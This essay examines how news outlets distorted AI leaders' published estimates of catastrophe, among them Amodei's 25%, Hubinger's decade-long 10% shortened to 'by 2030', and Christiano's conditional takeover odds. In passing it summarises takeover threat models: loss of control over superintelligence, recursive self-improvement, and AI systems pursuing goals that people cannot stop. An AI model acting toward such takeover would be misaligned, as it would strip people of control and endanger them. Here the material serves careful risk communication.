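Axios's article defined p(doom) as the probability that "things go south with AI", and added "specifically that it destroys humanity". The first phrase fits Amodei's answer well, but the second describes a much narrower event. The definition comes before his remark about hating the term, so readers already have a meaning in mind when they reach that remark. In a post on X with a clip of the exchange, Axios described the question as being about AI ending in disaster. The reports don't quote VandeHei's question, so it is unclear which description is more accurate.

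TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* tried to explain what Amodei meant. Its list included threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. TechRadar quoted nothing from the summit to support the list, but it is close to what he had reportedly included in 2023. "Society-ending" is a reasonable summary of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, because a society can end without everyone in it dying. "Apocalypse" is harder to defend. The article also compared the risk to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding whenever the driver turns the key. An explosion suggests certain death for whoever is inside, which is more than Amodei had claimed.

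Windows Central both understated and overstated what Amodei said. Its headline warned of a "25% chance that AI could threaten job losses and security risks", which is far milder than anything in his answer. The headline also understated his concern about employment, since he had forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The article dropped "entry-level" from that forecast, which overstated the job losses. In its last few paragraphs, the 25% became the chance of "AI dooming us all".

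News reports also changed or left out Amodei's optimistic estimate. He gave a 75% chance that things would go extremely well, but Windows Central reported it as the chance that AI won't doom us, which would include a future of mass unemployment and permanent stagnation. Axios kept his wording in its article but left the 75% out of its headline and post, so many people saw only the pessimistic part of his estimate.

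### Where the lower end went

Axios reported that Amodei had "been on the record with a (p)doom number of 25% in the past". If this refers to what he said in 2023, Axios reported the top of a range as his estimate. But he may have given a plain 25% on another occasion. Axios had been pairing him with Musk since a June 2025 column, and its summit report again listed Musk's estimate after Amodei's.

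However, Amodei himself gave the single number in the 2025 reports; reporters didn't reduce a range to get it. He may have become more pessimistic since 2023, or he may have picked the top of his old range because "one in four" is easy to say on a stage. Since 25% lies within that range, his answer doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

Wikipedia's table of p(doom) figures lists Amodei at 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025, and cites the Axios article about the summit. But the only figure of his in that article is 25%. The range dates from 2023, so a reader would wrongly think he had repeated it at the summit. Footnotes explain what some of the other figures in the table cover, including Bengio's, but there is none for Amodei's. The range is a defensible choice, since one he has given more than once probably describes his view better than one quick answer, but it needs a different date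 and source.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, two Axios articles gave different versions of Amodei's estimate. Scribner wrote that he had estimated a 10% to 25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". The other article, about the panic over AI and extinction, reported that he had told Axios there was a 25% chance things go "really, really badly".

Both sentences are accurate, but the second is more misleading. Axios used it to show that influential people had "echoed" the position of Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose post had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Earlier in the same passage, Axios gave Hinton's odds of extinction. A reader would reasonably conclude that Amodei puts the chance of extinction at 25%, though Axios never wrote that.

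Amodei's estimate of doom could easily be confused with another of his estimates that stops at 25%. The Decoder reported that he saw a "20 to 25 percent chance" of AI progress stalling within two years because of technical hurdles or a shortage of data and computing power. A stall would probably delay the dangers he warns about, so this is close to the opposite of a doom estimate.

### Bloomberg, June 2026

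Amodei returned to the range in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, released in an extended version on 17 June as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to a summary on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, he "reaffirmed" a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse". Chang had asked 40 seconds earlier whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. According to the summary, he also said that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it.

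The phrase "civilizational collapse" may be the site's, but it is close to what Amodei said in 2023. It also means something different from extinction. The same range appears again, which suggests that the 25% he gave at the summit was its upper end and that his overall estimate had changed little in almost three years.

*Dario Amodei's full picture*, the AI Corner newsletter's list of takeaways from the Bloomberg film, put the odds of collapse at 10% to 25% in its text. But its subtitle refers to "a 25% collapse bet", and the heading of the relevant section refers to "A 25% chance of collapse". CryptoRank's headline shortened the range in the same way in 2023.

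The newsletter also quotes an exchange that may explain why people remember the 25% figure. Someone observes that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 25% chance of crashing, and the reply begins, "That's right. 25% is too high." The newsletter runs the lines together as if Amodei had said all of them, but "That's right" makes more sense as an answer, so Chang, the interviewer, probably made the comparison and Amodei agreed. If so, Chang was the one who chose the upper end. The comparison also changes the event, because passengers usually die in a plane crash. It helps explain why a 25% risk is unacceptable, but it is a poor guide to how many people Amodei expects to survive.

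He added that Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower". So he regards it as something people can change, which a bare percentage in a list doesn't convey.

Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei complained about press coverage of his job forecasts, which he said "always get cut out of context to three seconds". He said he had meant that he didn't know what would happen, and that the number was "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be". In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, the shorter film, he denied that his warnings were marketing and said his message was "definitely not doom is coming".

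Amodei's complaint would be fair if he applied it to the summit clip that Axios posted, which included the 25% but not the 75%. But it doesn't excuse him entirely. When he was asked about doom in front of a live audience in September 2025, he could have said what he meant, but he described the bad outcome only as things going "really, really badly." If he sees his odds of catastrophe as an order-of-magnitude estimate, he may not care much whether reporters print 25% or 10% to 25%. Readers who compare his odds with Hubinger's or Hinton's have no way of knowing how rough he means them to be.

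### Two essays

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay on the risks of AI. Axios, which received it in advance, described it as a warning of "civilization-level damage absent smart, speedy intervention". Most reports of his percentages include no such condition.

Axios quoted the essay's predictions that AI would disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years and might be more capable than everyone in only one to two, but it quoted no overall probability of catastrophe. Amodei described the dangers themselves in words, seeing a "serious risk" of a major biological attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him. He also named AI companies, his own industry, as a source of danger, including through their control over what millions of users see.

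All of these would count as things going really, really badly, and people would survive most of them. *The Adolescence of Technology* also contains a phrase that a careless reporter could turn into a percentage. Amodei writes that there is "a decent chance" that the world will eventually need much more significant action than the limited rules he favours today, which is a forecast about policy rather than extinction.

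Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" came out in September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. CEOInterviews.AI's profile page, *Dario Amodei*, summarises it as a warning that humanity could lose control of AI, with cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the possible results, and says he agreed with Coxon that AI could pose existential risks. The page gives no odds in its account of the essay and the interviews that followed. In one quotation on the page, he names two challenges: a "loss of control accident" or something similarly serious, and too much power in too few hands, which is another outcome that could be disastrous even if everyone survived.

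### Did he accept the word "doom"?

There is a case for reading Amodei's figure as a chance of extinction. VandeHei asked for his p(doom), and Amodei knew that the term usually suggests extinction. He gave a percentage straight away, though he could have refused, as Hinton did in 2023 when CBS asked him for a number, or said that his figure covered more than extinction. A journalist could reasonably assume that he was answering the question asked.

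The term p(doom) has no agreed meaning, even among people who like it, so accepting the question wouldn't commit him to the narrowest definition. He also objected to the term and described the outcome in his own words. The objection alone proves little, because the reports don't give his reason, and he may dislike the term because it sounds flippant. But his new wording matters because it resembles his 2023 description, which he gave in a longer conversation and which reportedly included misuse and conflict. In the Bloomberg summary, he also talks about civilisation.

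On this evidence, "Amodei puts his p(doom) at 25%" is a fair report of the summit, as long as the reporter doesn't define p(doom) as the chance of human extinction. "Amodei sees a 25% chance of catastrophe" is better, and "10% to 25%" is better still as a summary of what he has said over the years. "Amodei sees a 25% chance of extinction" is wrong, because his estimate covers a range of bad outcomes, of which extinction is the worst. He seems to think extinction is possible, and his private odds of it could be high. VandeHei could have asked him how much of the 25% involved everyone dying.

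## How did one Anthropic researcher's estimate come to mean "by 2030"?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", or by about September 2036. Several outlets then shortened the period to "this decade" or moved its end to 2030. The 2030 date came from Jacob Coxon, who had given no odds and whose post Hubinger was answering.

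### The posts of 8 September

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, only four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the third he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was describing other people's beliefs, and "could" means only that they think the chance is above zero.

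Hubinger answered 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps on the copies in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He quoted Coxon's third post, called it correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his own odds as well, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to do so.

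Hubinger soon posted a follow-up, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces in English. He cited Anthropic's latest Risk Report and said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

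Coxon's opening post had 167 million views when Geudens (2026) embedded it in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* on 12 September. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) noted that Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning, reached 6 million. The deadline is in Coxon's third post, not the opening one. The third post had 24.1 million views in Zeteo's copy, and Hubinger's reply to it had 40.2 million. One person can account for several views, but Hubinger's estimate spread further than the sentence he was answering.

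Free Press Journal reported that Coxon's message had drawn more than 115 million views and that he had written about the end of the decade in the same post. Those views were for the opening post, which did not contain the sentence about the end of the decade.

### Two meanings of "decade"

X shows a quoted post inside the reply, so people who saw Hubinger's estimate also saw Coxon's deadline just below it. Hubinger began by saying that Coxon was correct. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the two men had made the same claim and that Hubinger had added a number.

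The mistake was easier to make because Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade". Coxon used "the end of the decade" to mean the end of the 2020s, while Hubinger almost certainly used "the next decade" to mean the next ten years. "This decade" normally means the 2020s, so it fits Coxon's phrase but moves Hubinger's deadline about six years earlier.

The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* contains both versions. The points at the top say Anthropic's safety researchers warn that superhuman systems could seize critical infrastructure and that there is more than a 10% chance that advanced AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The article itself correctly attributes the end-of-the-decade timeframe to Coxon and the next-decade timeframe to Hubinger. Someone who read only the points at the top would get the wrong deadline and think several researchers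 had made the estimate.

Paddo made the same slip in the short description that search engines and social networks display with a link. There, the alignment lead puts the odds of extinction at "over 10% this decade". The post itself quotes him correctly.

Shendruk (2026) went further and gave the year in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an essay in her newsletter Not-Ship. She quoted Hubinger word for word, and a few lines later restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". She argues in the essay that the number is a hunch with no data behind it, so she had no reason to make it more frightening. She probably took "decade" to mean the 2020s, and the Los Angeles Times points seem to be based on the same reading.

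The most heavily altered version is the headline of Chen (2026) on Auton AI News, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. It changes the deadline, drops "more than" and attributes the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger. The article itself has all three correct. Its first lines attribute the end-of-decade timeframe to Coxon, and the odds and the next-decade timeframe to Hubinger.

"By 2030" is a fair summary of Coxon's deadline when no percentage is attached. The headline of *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, an account of his resignation in Croatia's Dalmacija Danas, includes "do 2030." ("by 2030") and gives no odds. The year became an error only when writers combined it with Hubinger's 10%.

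Turkish reports made Coxon's warning milder by moving his deadline later, whereas the English mistake made Hubinger's more severe. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, reports his claim that people in the industry believe AI could kill humanity "within 10 years". A second TRT Haber story, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, quotes him referring to "the end of the 10 years" and later gives his deadline as "within 10 years", next to Hubinger's ten-year estimate. The usual Turkish expression for a decade literally means "ten years", so the difference between the two men's deadlines disappeared in translation.

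Axios's opening line also applied "this decade" to a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who had written that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen "in the next few years". No single phrase would have been accurate for all three researchers.

Some headlines left out both the number and the date. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), from El Paso's News Radio 690 KTSM, uses only "Soon", although the page's summary gives odds of more than 10% within a decade. The station tagged the page "ai-assisted", so software may have helped write the headline. "Soon" suggests months or a few years, and the headline leaves out that Hubinger thought survival could be much more likely than extinction.

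### What the shorter deadline does to the odds

A 10% chance over ten years and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 imply different levels of risk per year. To compare them, we can assume for illustration that the risk is the same every year, though Hubinger didn't make that assumption.

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years means a 90% chance that humanity survives all ten. If the risk is constant, the chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The end of 2030 is roughly 4.3 years after 8 September 2026, so the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%.

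Changing only the date more than doubles the implied risk. For the chance to reach 10% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.4%, which is 2.3 times what the original estimate implies. At that rate, the chance over the full ten years would be about 22%. If readers take "by 2030" to mean before 2030 begins, there are only 3.3 years, and the yearly risk has to be about three times the original.

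The real risk, as Hubinger describes it, is unlikely to be constant. He thinks present models pose little danger and fears a system that doesn't exist yet. A 10% chance over ten years is compatible with very different odds for the period up to 2030:

| How the 10% is spread over the ten years | Chance of extinction by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| The same risk every year | 4.4% |
| A yearly risk that starts at zero and rises steadily | 1.9% |
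| All of the risk comes after 2030 | 0% |
| All of the risk comes before the end of 2030 | 10% |

The last row is conceivable, since someone might expect superintelligence by 2029 and think that it will either kill us soon after or never. Hubinger's remark that recursive self-improvement is happening faster than expected slightly supports that reading. But if he thinks most of the danger will come before 2031, he hasn't said so, and a reporter can't infer it from his post.

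A better defence of "by 2030" is that Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets a minimum. If his actual estimate for the decade were 30%, a constant risk would give about 14% by the end of 2030, and "more than 10% by 2030" would be true of his beliefs. He had also told readers that Coxon was correct, in reply to a post about the end of the decade. However, Coxon's sentence was only that AI could kill us all by then, and Hubinger repeated the possibility without the date. When he gave a number, he chose a longer period. "By 2030" therefore credits him with a prediction he didn't make, though he might accept it if asked.

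Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains why forecasters care about dates. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts often make predictions too vague to check and recommends tying each forecast to something measurable, with a deadline. Hubinger's estimate meets this standard better than most statements about AI catastrophe because it gives a clear event ("all humans") and a clear period (ten years). As Harford notes, nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but people still need the date to decide how urgently to act.

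Harford also cites a project of Tetlock's in which AI systems forecast disasters. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These odds can't be used to check Hubinger's, because his are for a different event. But a reporter who gave the 5% figure for 2030 would raise the systems' upper limit for that year tenfold.

### Whose estimate was it?

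In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) complains that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from Anthropic's "alignment science lead" and assume that it is an expert estimate. Gold thinks this is a mistake because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger's job was a large part of the news, and some reports misstated it.

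*Shut It Down*, from South Africa's Briefly News, calls Hubinger a "Former Anthropic Employee" in its headline and a former insider in the text, but he still worked there. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes him and Marks as current employees, and Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* refers to a colleague of Coxon's "who still works there". Briefly had apparently combined Hubinger with Coxon, who had left.

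The mistake changes how the warning sounds. People often suspect a former employee of holding a grudge, and a former employee has less to lose by criticising the company. Hubinger, however, was describing the shortcomings of a plan that his own team was supposed to produce. The headline also puts "Shut It Down" in quotation marks, although Briefly quotes nothing like it from Hubinger. The nearest match is from a commenter under a video, who jokes that if AI started giving billionaires' money to the poor, "they'd find a way to shut it down".

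Red Hot Cyber's *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026) calls Hubinger a specialist in cybersecurity, which is mostly about keeping attackers out of computers. His field is alignment, which is about whether an AI system does what people intend.

凤凰网, which credited the "more than 10%" to Coxon in its account of Hinton's *Newsnight* interview, also called Coxon Anthropic's "top AI safety researcher". That description fits Hubinger, not Coxon, who worked on pretraining. A writer seems to have known the job title of the person who gave the estimate and attached the most famous name in the story. 凤凰网 credits Business Insider for its report, but it is unclear from the rewrite alone which of the two made the mistake. Further down, 凤凰网 quotes Coxon's own post about the end of the decade, so its readers see one man giving two deadlines.

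Coxon's appearance on *TMZ Live* on 11 September made the mistake harder to call one. According to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), he said there was a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things in check. TMZ paraphrased him, so we don't know whether he offered the figure or accepted one from a presenter. He may have been repeating Hubinger's odds.

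Stories published after that interview can fairly attribute a 10% estimate to Coxon, as long as they include the ten-year period and the condition, but the Auton AI News headline and the 凤凰网 article came out before it. The interview doesn't support "by 2030" either. Coxon's post supplied that date, but he used a ten-year period when he gave a number. TMZ promised in its headline to reveal *when* robots could wipe out humanity, as if he had predicted a date.

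### "I" and "we"

The third change of speaker was from Hubinger to his employer. His post made this change easy to make because he used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, though he used "I personally" for the odds. "We" could mean Anthropic's staff or, because he was agreeing with Coxon, everyone who builds AI, but in either case he gave the odds only as his own.

The headline of Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* goes on to describe AI companies as "knowing 'AI could kill all humans within next decade'". It leaves out the 10% figure and presents one man's estimate as something the industry knows. The article itself accurately reports that Hubinger "personally believes" it.

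Other staff shared his fear but not his figure. In a post collected by Zeteo, Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. She and Marks both wrote in a personal capacity. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", though he thought AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocked the variety of replies to Coxon, caricaturing them as one researcher under 10%, another over 10% and another above 50%. That caricature is closer to the truth than a headline that implies a company position.

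The estimate was not purely private, though. Paddo argues that a resignation endorsed by the company's alignment lead, with a number attached, amounts to a disclosure. Hubinger knows more than outsiders about Anthropic's plans for controlling superintelligence, and his admission that there was no adequate plan was a statement about the company. An accurate report can make that point and still present the 10% as his own estimate.

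### Reports that kept the statement whole

Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, told readers that Hubinger's statement didn't mean Anthropic had officially assigned a 10% probability to human extinction, and repeated this in a disclaimer at the end. It also included his view that the risk from today's models was low. Its one mistake was to merge his two sentences into an edited one and put it in quotation marks, which kept his meaning but not his exact words.

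Other reports kept the two researchers' claims separate in much less space. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* includes the ten-year period, credits an "Anthropic safety researcher", and separately quotes a "departing employee" about gambling with our lives. However, its subheading treats Hubinger's minimum as his estimate by joking that the odds are slightly lower than those of the New York Jets reaching the playoffs. A Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished as *How would AI actually kill us all?*, separates Coxon's deadline from Hubinger's odds in two short paragraphs. *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, on the video games site Attack of the Fanboy, quotes Hubinger's whole post.

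These examples weaken the excuse that headlines have no room for the deadline, since "in the next 10 years" is only 13 characters longer than "by 2030".

### The follow-up post

Hubinger's second post clarified which systems worried him but didn't restate the deadline. Most reports that used the post handled it well. But Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, on the San Francisco site SFist, added her own condition. According to the story's summary, current risks are low but there is a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the future "without proper safeguards".

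Neither post contains that condition. Hubinger gave his odds for the next decade as he expects it to go, which presumably includes some chance that researchers find good safeguards in time. Suppose he thought there was a 50% chance of that, and that good safeguards would remove the danger completely. An overall risk of 10% would then mean a 20% risk without them. Adding the condition therefore lowers his estimate. Maxwell also dropped "more than".

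Red Hot Cyber reported the follow-up accurately but garbled the first post. It quotes Hubinger as saying that "the percentage will exceed 10% within the next decade". This wording implies that the odds will rise, and that he might think they are below 10% now. The rest of the quotation also differs from his wording, as if the post had been translated into Italian and back into English.

*Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, from Canada's Western Standard, quotes the follow-up and gives both men's deadlines correctly. But it joins Hubinger's two sentences in the wrong order, so that the 10% is literally the chance that AI researchers "earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, though few readers would take it that way. Both errors come from breaking up a short post that the writers could have quoted in full.

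Anthropic doesn't seem to have adopted or disputed the figure. Attack of the Fanboy relayed a CNBC report that the company wasn't immediately available for comment. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He was endorsing Coxon's concerns in general, and the quoted remark doesn't mention 10% or 2030.

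Hubinger's follow-up is his only known clarification, and it leaves open the most useful question, which is how likely he thinks AI is to kill everyone before the end of this decade. He could settle what reports should say about 2030 by giving a separate estimate for that.

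## How were other leaders' and researchers' estimates changed?

Unlike Hubinger, who gave odds for one event over one period, Paul Christiano has published separate odds for several outcomes. His views are therefore harder to report, though mistakes in the reports are easier to identify. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. In 2023 one headline attributed to him an estimate of a 50% chance of doom and another a 20% chance of apocalypse. Both figures came from the same podcast.

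### Christiano's 50%

The hosts of *Bankless* asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023), he said there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead. He expected about a year of accelerating change once AI became a big deal, so many other troubles might feel like AI problems because they would follow so soon. "Overall," he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after" AI reaches human level.

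The 10% to 20% answered the hosts' question. The 50% covered a wider set of disasters and applied only once human-level AI existed.

The headline of the Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) dropped the condition. The article kept it but changed "doom" to "the destruction of humanity", a narrower event to which Christiano had given lower odds. Calling him ChatGPT's creator was also an exaggeration. His training method was important to ChatGPT, but he had left OpenAI the year before the chatbot came out. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, a rewrite of Business Insider's story, also called him one of ChatGPT's creators.

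Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the researcher's other estimate but kept only the top of its range. "Apocalypse" is a fair word for a takeover that leaves most people dead. The headline was less alarming than the Independent's and closer to what he had said about that event.

Christiano had already tried to prevent this confusion. On 27 April 2023, six days before the Independent's article, he posted a list of answers to different versions of the question "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?" He later told a reader that he wrote it largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast, possibly this one. These are the main figures:

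| Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% (part of the 22%) |
| Humans build AI that doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI that eventually does | 7% (part of the 22%) |
| Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% (part of the 20%) |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 46% |

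Paul Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The outcomes overlap, so the three totals can't be added together. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned his list into diagrams because its author found them easier to follow.

The 46% is the figure closest to the podcast's "50/50". Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The Independent therefore reported roughly the right number for the wrong event. Roughly half of the 46% covers outcomes without an AI takeover, and more than half covers outcomes in which most people survive. A reader who took "doom" to mean the destruction of humanity would have thought his odds of it were at least two and a half times what he had estimated.

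Even the 20% isn't an estimate of extinction. When a reader asked what "most humans" meant, Christiano said he had intended more than 50% of people. He also thought AI could well take over without killing everyone.

### Christiano in 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, saw a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expected that "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it before they have more reliable ways to align it, and wrote that "most people could die" if control is lost.

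The second passage sounds far more pessimistic than the first because it is conditional on someone building superintelligence before solving alignment. In a footnote, Christiano put the all-things-considered risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If "I expect" means about 80%, and we ignore other ways of losing control, the 15% risk implies that he saw roughly a 19% chance of anyone building such a system within three years.

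Axios quoted the conditional passage in full, so its readers could see both conditions. But it left out the footnote, and the article was full of other people's percentages. A reader could easily have placed Christiano among the most pessimistic, though his 15% for three years was of the same order as many of the others.

Headlines about the statement changed its condition or the event it described. In a headline beginning *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*, Mint reported that AI could "kill" most people. Mint put "kill" in quotation marks, but Christiano had written "die". The headline also left out the condition of superintelligence, which the article explained. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, applied "extinction" to a warning about loss of control. Christiano did mention mass death,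 but he said only that most people could die, not that everyone could.

In November Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in a series named after Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He said it was reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would act to lower them.

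Wells quoted Christiano accurately and at length, but under the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given even odds of takeover on the fastest path, followed by a reasonable likelihood that "many" would die, which together come to less than 50%. The subtitle may have been prompted by a different remark, in which Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. But when there are many possible causes of death, the most likely one can still have a probability well below half.

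*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) made the largest changes to an estimate. It begins with the claim that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's estimate covered three years, and the coin toss was close to his worst case, since it assumed that developers would build AI as quickly and easily as they could. The article quotes that condition two paragraphs after the opening claim.

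The "one year" in the headline has a different source. Wilkins quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" odds that within a year AI stops you from living normally "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". The headline left out the 20% and the collateral damage. Collateral damage covers people who survive and stay free but whose lives AI has badly disrupted, and it may account for much of the 20%.

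A few days after the lectures, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Christiano said there was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of takeover over the next year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quoted the sentence and reported that Christiano thought the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

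"About 10%" is a natural way to shorten that sentence for a headline, but it is more exact than what he said, because he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. His September figure of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio, since it is four times 1% and two-fifths of 10%. A reader who knew only the September footnote and the November headline would think that his estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks. He may well have grown more worried, since he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but the quoted remark doesn't show by how much.

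Patel (2026) gave a third number in the same interview, *Paul Christiano*, introducing Christiano as seeing a 1 in 3 chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is the chance that AI systems could overthrow the government, and his odds that they will are much lower.

By mid-November, then, a reporter could choose from at least six figures, each correct for its own event, period and condition:

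| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | irreversible loss of control | one year | none | 4% |
| September statement | irreversible loss of control | three years | none | 15% |
| Lectures | AI takeover | three years | AI developed as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Lectures, as Wilkins quotes them | death, enslavement or collateral damage | one year | none stated | "maybe 20 percent" |
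| Patel interview | AI takeover | one year | none stated | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Patel interview | superintelligence exists | one year | no slowing down | 1 in 3 |

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) shows that a short summary can include the condition attached to an estimate. The introduction to their edition of the lectures gives the odds as a coin flip "if we built AI as fast and as easily as we could" and adds that he speaks only for himself.

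### Comparisons that became numbers

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has declined to give a probability and offered comparisons instead, but Wikipedia's table lists him at "<0.01%", dated 7 April 2024. A footnote quotes him as saying doom is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The table cites a TechRadar story from that day, but it isn't clear whether TechRadar, a Wikipedia editor or the compiler of an earlier list turned the comparison into a percentage.

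The conversion of LeCun's "less likely than an asteroid" to under 0.01% is loose. An asteroid last caused a mass extinction about 66 million years ago. If such impacts happen once every 66 million years, the chance in any one century is about 0.00015%. LeCun gave no period, but over a century his comparison would put the odds at least 65 times lower than 0.01%. The table's figure is still true, since anything under 0.00015% is also under 0.01%.

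LeCun's other comparison might not imply odds below 0.01%. Scribner reported that LeCun considers any guess a wild one but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who sees a 5% chance of nuclear holocaust this century, and takes "a lot less likely" to mean a tenth as likely, would put the odds of doom at 0.5%, fifty times the ceiling in the table. LeCun probably meant only that the danger is too small to worry about. Both comparisons express that well, but a threshold of 0.01% makes it look as if he had calculated the odds.

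In one case the conversion isn't misleading. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the odds to those of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him, which is so unlikely that "c. 0%" in the table is a fair rounding.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both have ">0%" in the table. Altman's entry comes from an interview in October 2025 and Hassabis's from one in February 2024. According to the footnotes, Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously", while Hassabis thought it "worth researching really carefully". Those phrases give some idea of how worried each man is, which ">0%" hardly does, because it is equally true of Booch's oxygen example. Sorting the column by size would also put the two executives next to the investor Marc Andreessen, who has 0%, though a risk big enough to take seriously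 might be 5% or 20%.

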